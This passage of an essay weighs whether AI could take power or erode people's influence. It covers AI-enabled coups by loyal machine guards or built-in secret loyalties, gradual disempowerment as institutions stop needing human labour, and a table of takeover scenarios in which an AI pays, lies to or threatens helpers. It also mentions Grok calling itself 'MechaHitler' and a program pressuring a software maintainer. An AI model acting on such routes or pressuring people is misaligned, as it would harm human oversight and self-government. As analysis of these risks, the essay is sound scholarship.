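Withholding access protects people only if institutions actually do it. AI as Normal Technology offers evidence that people adopt AI slowly. For example, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used its "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after their release. But slow average adoption gives little protection against an AI that needs only one careless institution. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" after an update. The company briefly took it down and then restored it, and people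 kept asking it questions.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, trained people already cheat victims out of billions of dollars a year, and software can hold many more conversations at once than a person can. An AI that pays somebody £200 doesn't need to persuade him to act against what he sees as his own interests. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly.

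*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, argues that gradual effects don't prove that AI resembles earlier technologies, because the effects may be gradual only at first. But Narayanan and Kapoor's case rests mainly on the many human decisions between a new capability and its effects, each of which is a chance to intervene. A stronger objection would be that AI may take over those decisions.

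Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi doubt that an AI is an actor whose authority people could accept or refuse. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they call it a category error to think of large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They compare them to markets and bureaucracies, which also process information on a huge scale and which people have often talked about as if they had minds. On this view, we should ask about the legitimacy of the people and organisations that use AI.

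However, an AI could direct people without being an agent or an accepted authority. The clerk obeys a bureaucracy because she accepts its rules, but a rise in the price of bread changes what she buys whether or not she considers the price legitimate. Software that set prices, wages and credit limits could influence her in the same way. A program also doesn't need motives of its own to pressure somebody, as the matplotlib maintainer's case shows.

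### Guards that don't refuse

In August 1991 Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow to reverse Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. Members of Alpha, an elite KGB unit, refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed after three days.

People who seize power have needed many others to help them or stand aside. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this need. If AI can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, far fewer people have the chance to refuse. A head of government could commission AI systems that are loyal to him alone. A developer could build in a secret loyalty, or a small group could keep for itself the systems that are best at planning and hacking.

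Hume's argument that a ruler depends on his guards' opinions would then no longer apply, because reliable machines could replace all the guards, from the 50,000 enforcers in the earlier example down to the last six. The ruler wouldn't have to pay or frighten the machines, and none would change sides because it expected the others to.

The ruler would still have to keep control of the system that commands the machines. An officer who plots against a ruler must win over other officers, any of whom may betray him, but someone who stole the right credentials or had trained the machines might turn all of them against the ruler at once. If the machines had aims of their own, the ruler would again depend on his guards' opinions, and he would know less about what those opinions were.

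Machine guards might also fail when a ruler most needed them, such as in the rare event that a million people gathered in the main square. Farrell and Shalizi point out that statistical models become more accurate in common situations by becoming less accurate in rare ones, and may give no sign that a situation is unfamiliar.

*Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a post from 2026, applies the coup argument to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking skills. It predicts that rival models will catch up, which would let a smaller group with less technical expertise attack important digital systems. Such a group might not need overwhelming force if it could cause disruption at the right moment. That is plausible for seizing power, which may take only days, but to govern afterwards the group would need people or machines to collect taxes and keep the electricity on.

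### Who repairs the guards

The best reply to the idea of rule by machine guards is that people have to build, repair and supply the machines. If a ruler had 50,000 machines and needed one technician for every 25, he would depend on 2,000 technicians, as well as the people who make spare parts and run the power stations.

The technicians could refuse, as the Alpha unit did, but their refusal would take much longer to have an effect. If 2% of the machines broke down each month and nobody repaired them, half would still be working after nearly three years. If 10% broke down each month, it would take more than six months to lose half. Meanwhile, the ruler could use the remaining machines to threaten the technicians. A refusal by power station workers could take effect sooner, which is a reason for the ruler to guard them first.

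Threats are a poor way to get careful work, as Fenoaltea argued about slavery, and a frightened technician can ruin a machine without anyone noticing. But threats sometimes work. Stalin's secret police ran prison design bureaus, and in one of them Andrei Tupolev and other imprisoned engineers designed a successful bomber. The engineers ate better than camp prisoners and could hope for release, so the authorities were again combining threats with rewards.

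Foreign suppliers would be harder to coerce. The most advanced machines for printing computer chips have more than 100,000 parts, which come from firms in several countries. A ruler who controlled only one country would have to buy much of what his guards needed, and the sellers or their governments could refuse. This protection would disappear if machines could mine, manufacture and repair everything themselves. People would probably have to help build such an economy first, and in doing so would give up some of their power to refuse.

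### Losing influence without a coup

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of society without a coup, a hostile AI or a single great advance in technology. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, competition pushes institutions to rely on it, and they have less reason to listen to people.

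This argument fits Levi's account of why rulers bargain with taxpayers. Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on people's earnings. If the people who pay half of those taxes stop paying, it loses 40% of its revenue. If it gets only 10% from people's earnings and the rest from companies run by machines, the same tax strike costs it 5%. It can then afford to ignore the strikers, even if they all think it has no right to tax them.

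People can have political influence even when nobody needs their labour. Pensioners do little paid work, and most could not fight, yet politicians court them because they vote. Their votes count as long as judges, officials and soldiers would object to a government that ignored an election. If machines did those jobs as well, pensioners' influence would depend on whether the machines would object.

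People would also have to accept the change while it was happening. Voters might agree to a faster tax office and then to cheaper policing, and shareholders might replace one department at a time with AI. Each step could be sensible on its own, so people could consent to all of them and end up with a government that no longer needed their consent. They would have accepted the authority of existing institutions without deciding that an AI had a right to rule.

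*Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, identifies their shared assumption that technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. People who have lost their incomes but can still vote, strike or block a building site may well interrupt it, since they have a motive and the means. They would have to act while the machines still depended on them, and they might not know when that period was ending.

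### Time and inspection

Much of the disagreement is about how long an AI or a ruler would need human help and how easily either could check the helpers' work.

| Scenario | How long people must help | How easy it is to check their work | What might be enough to get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's parcels | Hours | Easy, if the mixture either works or doesn't | A payment, a lie or a threat |
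| Karnofsky's hidden headquarters | Probably years | Easy to see whether the servers run, hard to see who has talked | Wages from a company that its staff accept |
| A ruler's machine guards | Until machines can repair and supply one another | Hard for repairs, because a fault may appear months later | Good pay, perhaps backed by threats |
| Gradual disempowerment | Decades, with less help needed each year | Easier as machines take over more of the work | Acceptance of existing governments and companies |

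Both conditions can change, because AI can also make work easier to check. Cameras and software that reviewed every hour of the clerk's work would catch shirking sooner, which would lower the premium in Shapiro and Stiglitz's model. An AI that had to rely on pay could then afford more kinds of human work than the model suggests today's employers can.

It is less clear whether better monitoring would make threats more useful, because Dari-Mattiacci and Fenoaltea disagree about this in their theories of slavery. Monitoring also detects only what somebody knows to look for. A system with enough cameras might notice the cracked pallet without the clerk's help but might miss a fault in its own power supply that only the technician understands.
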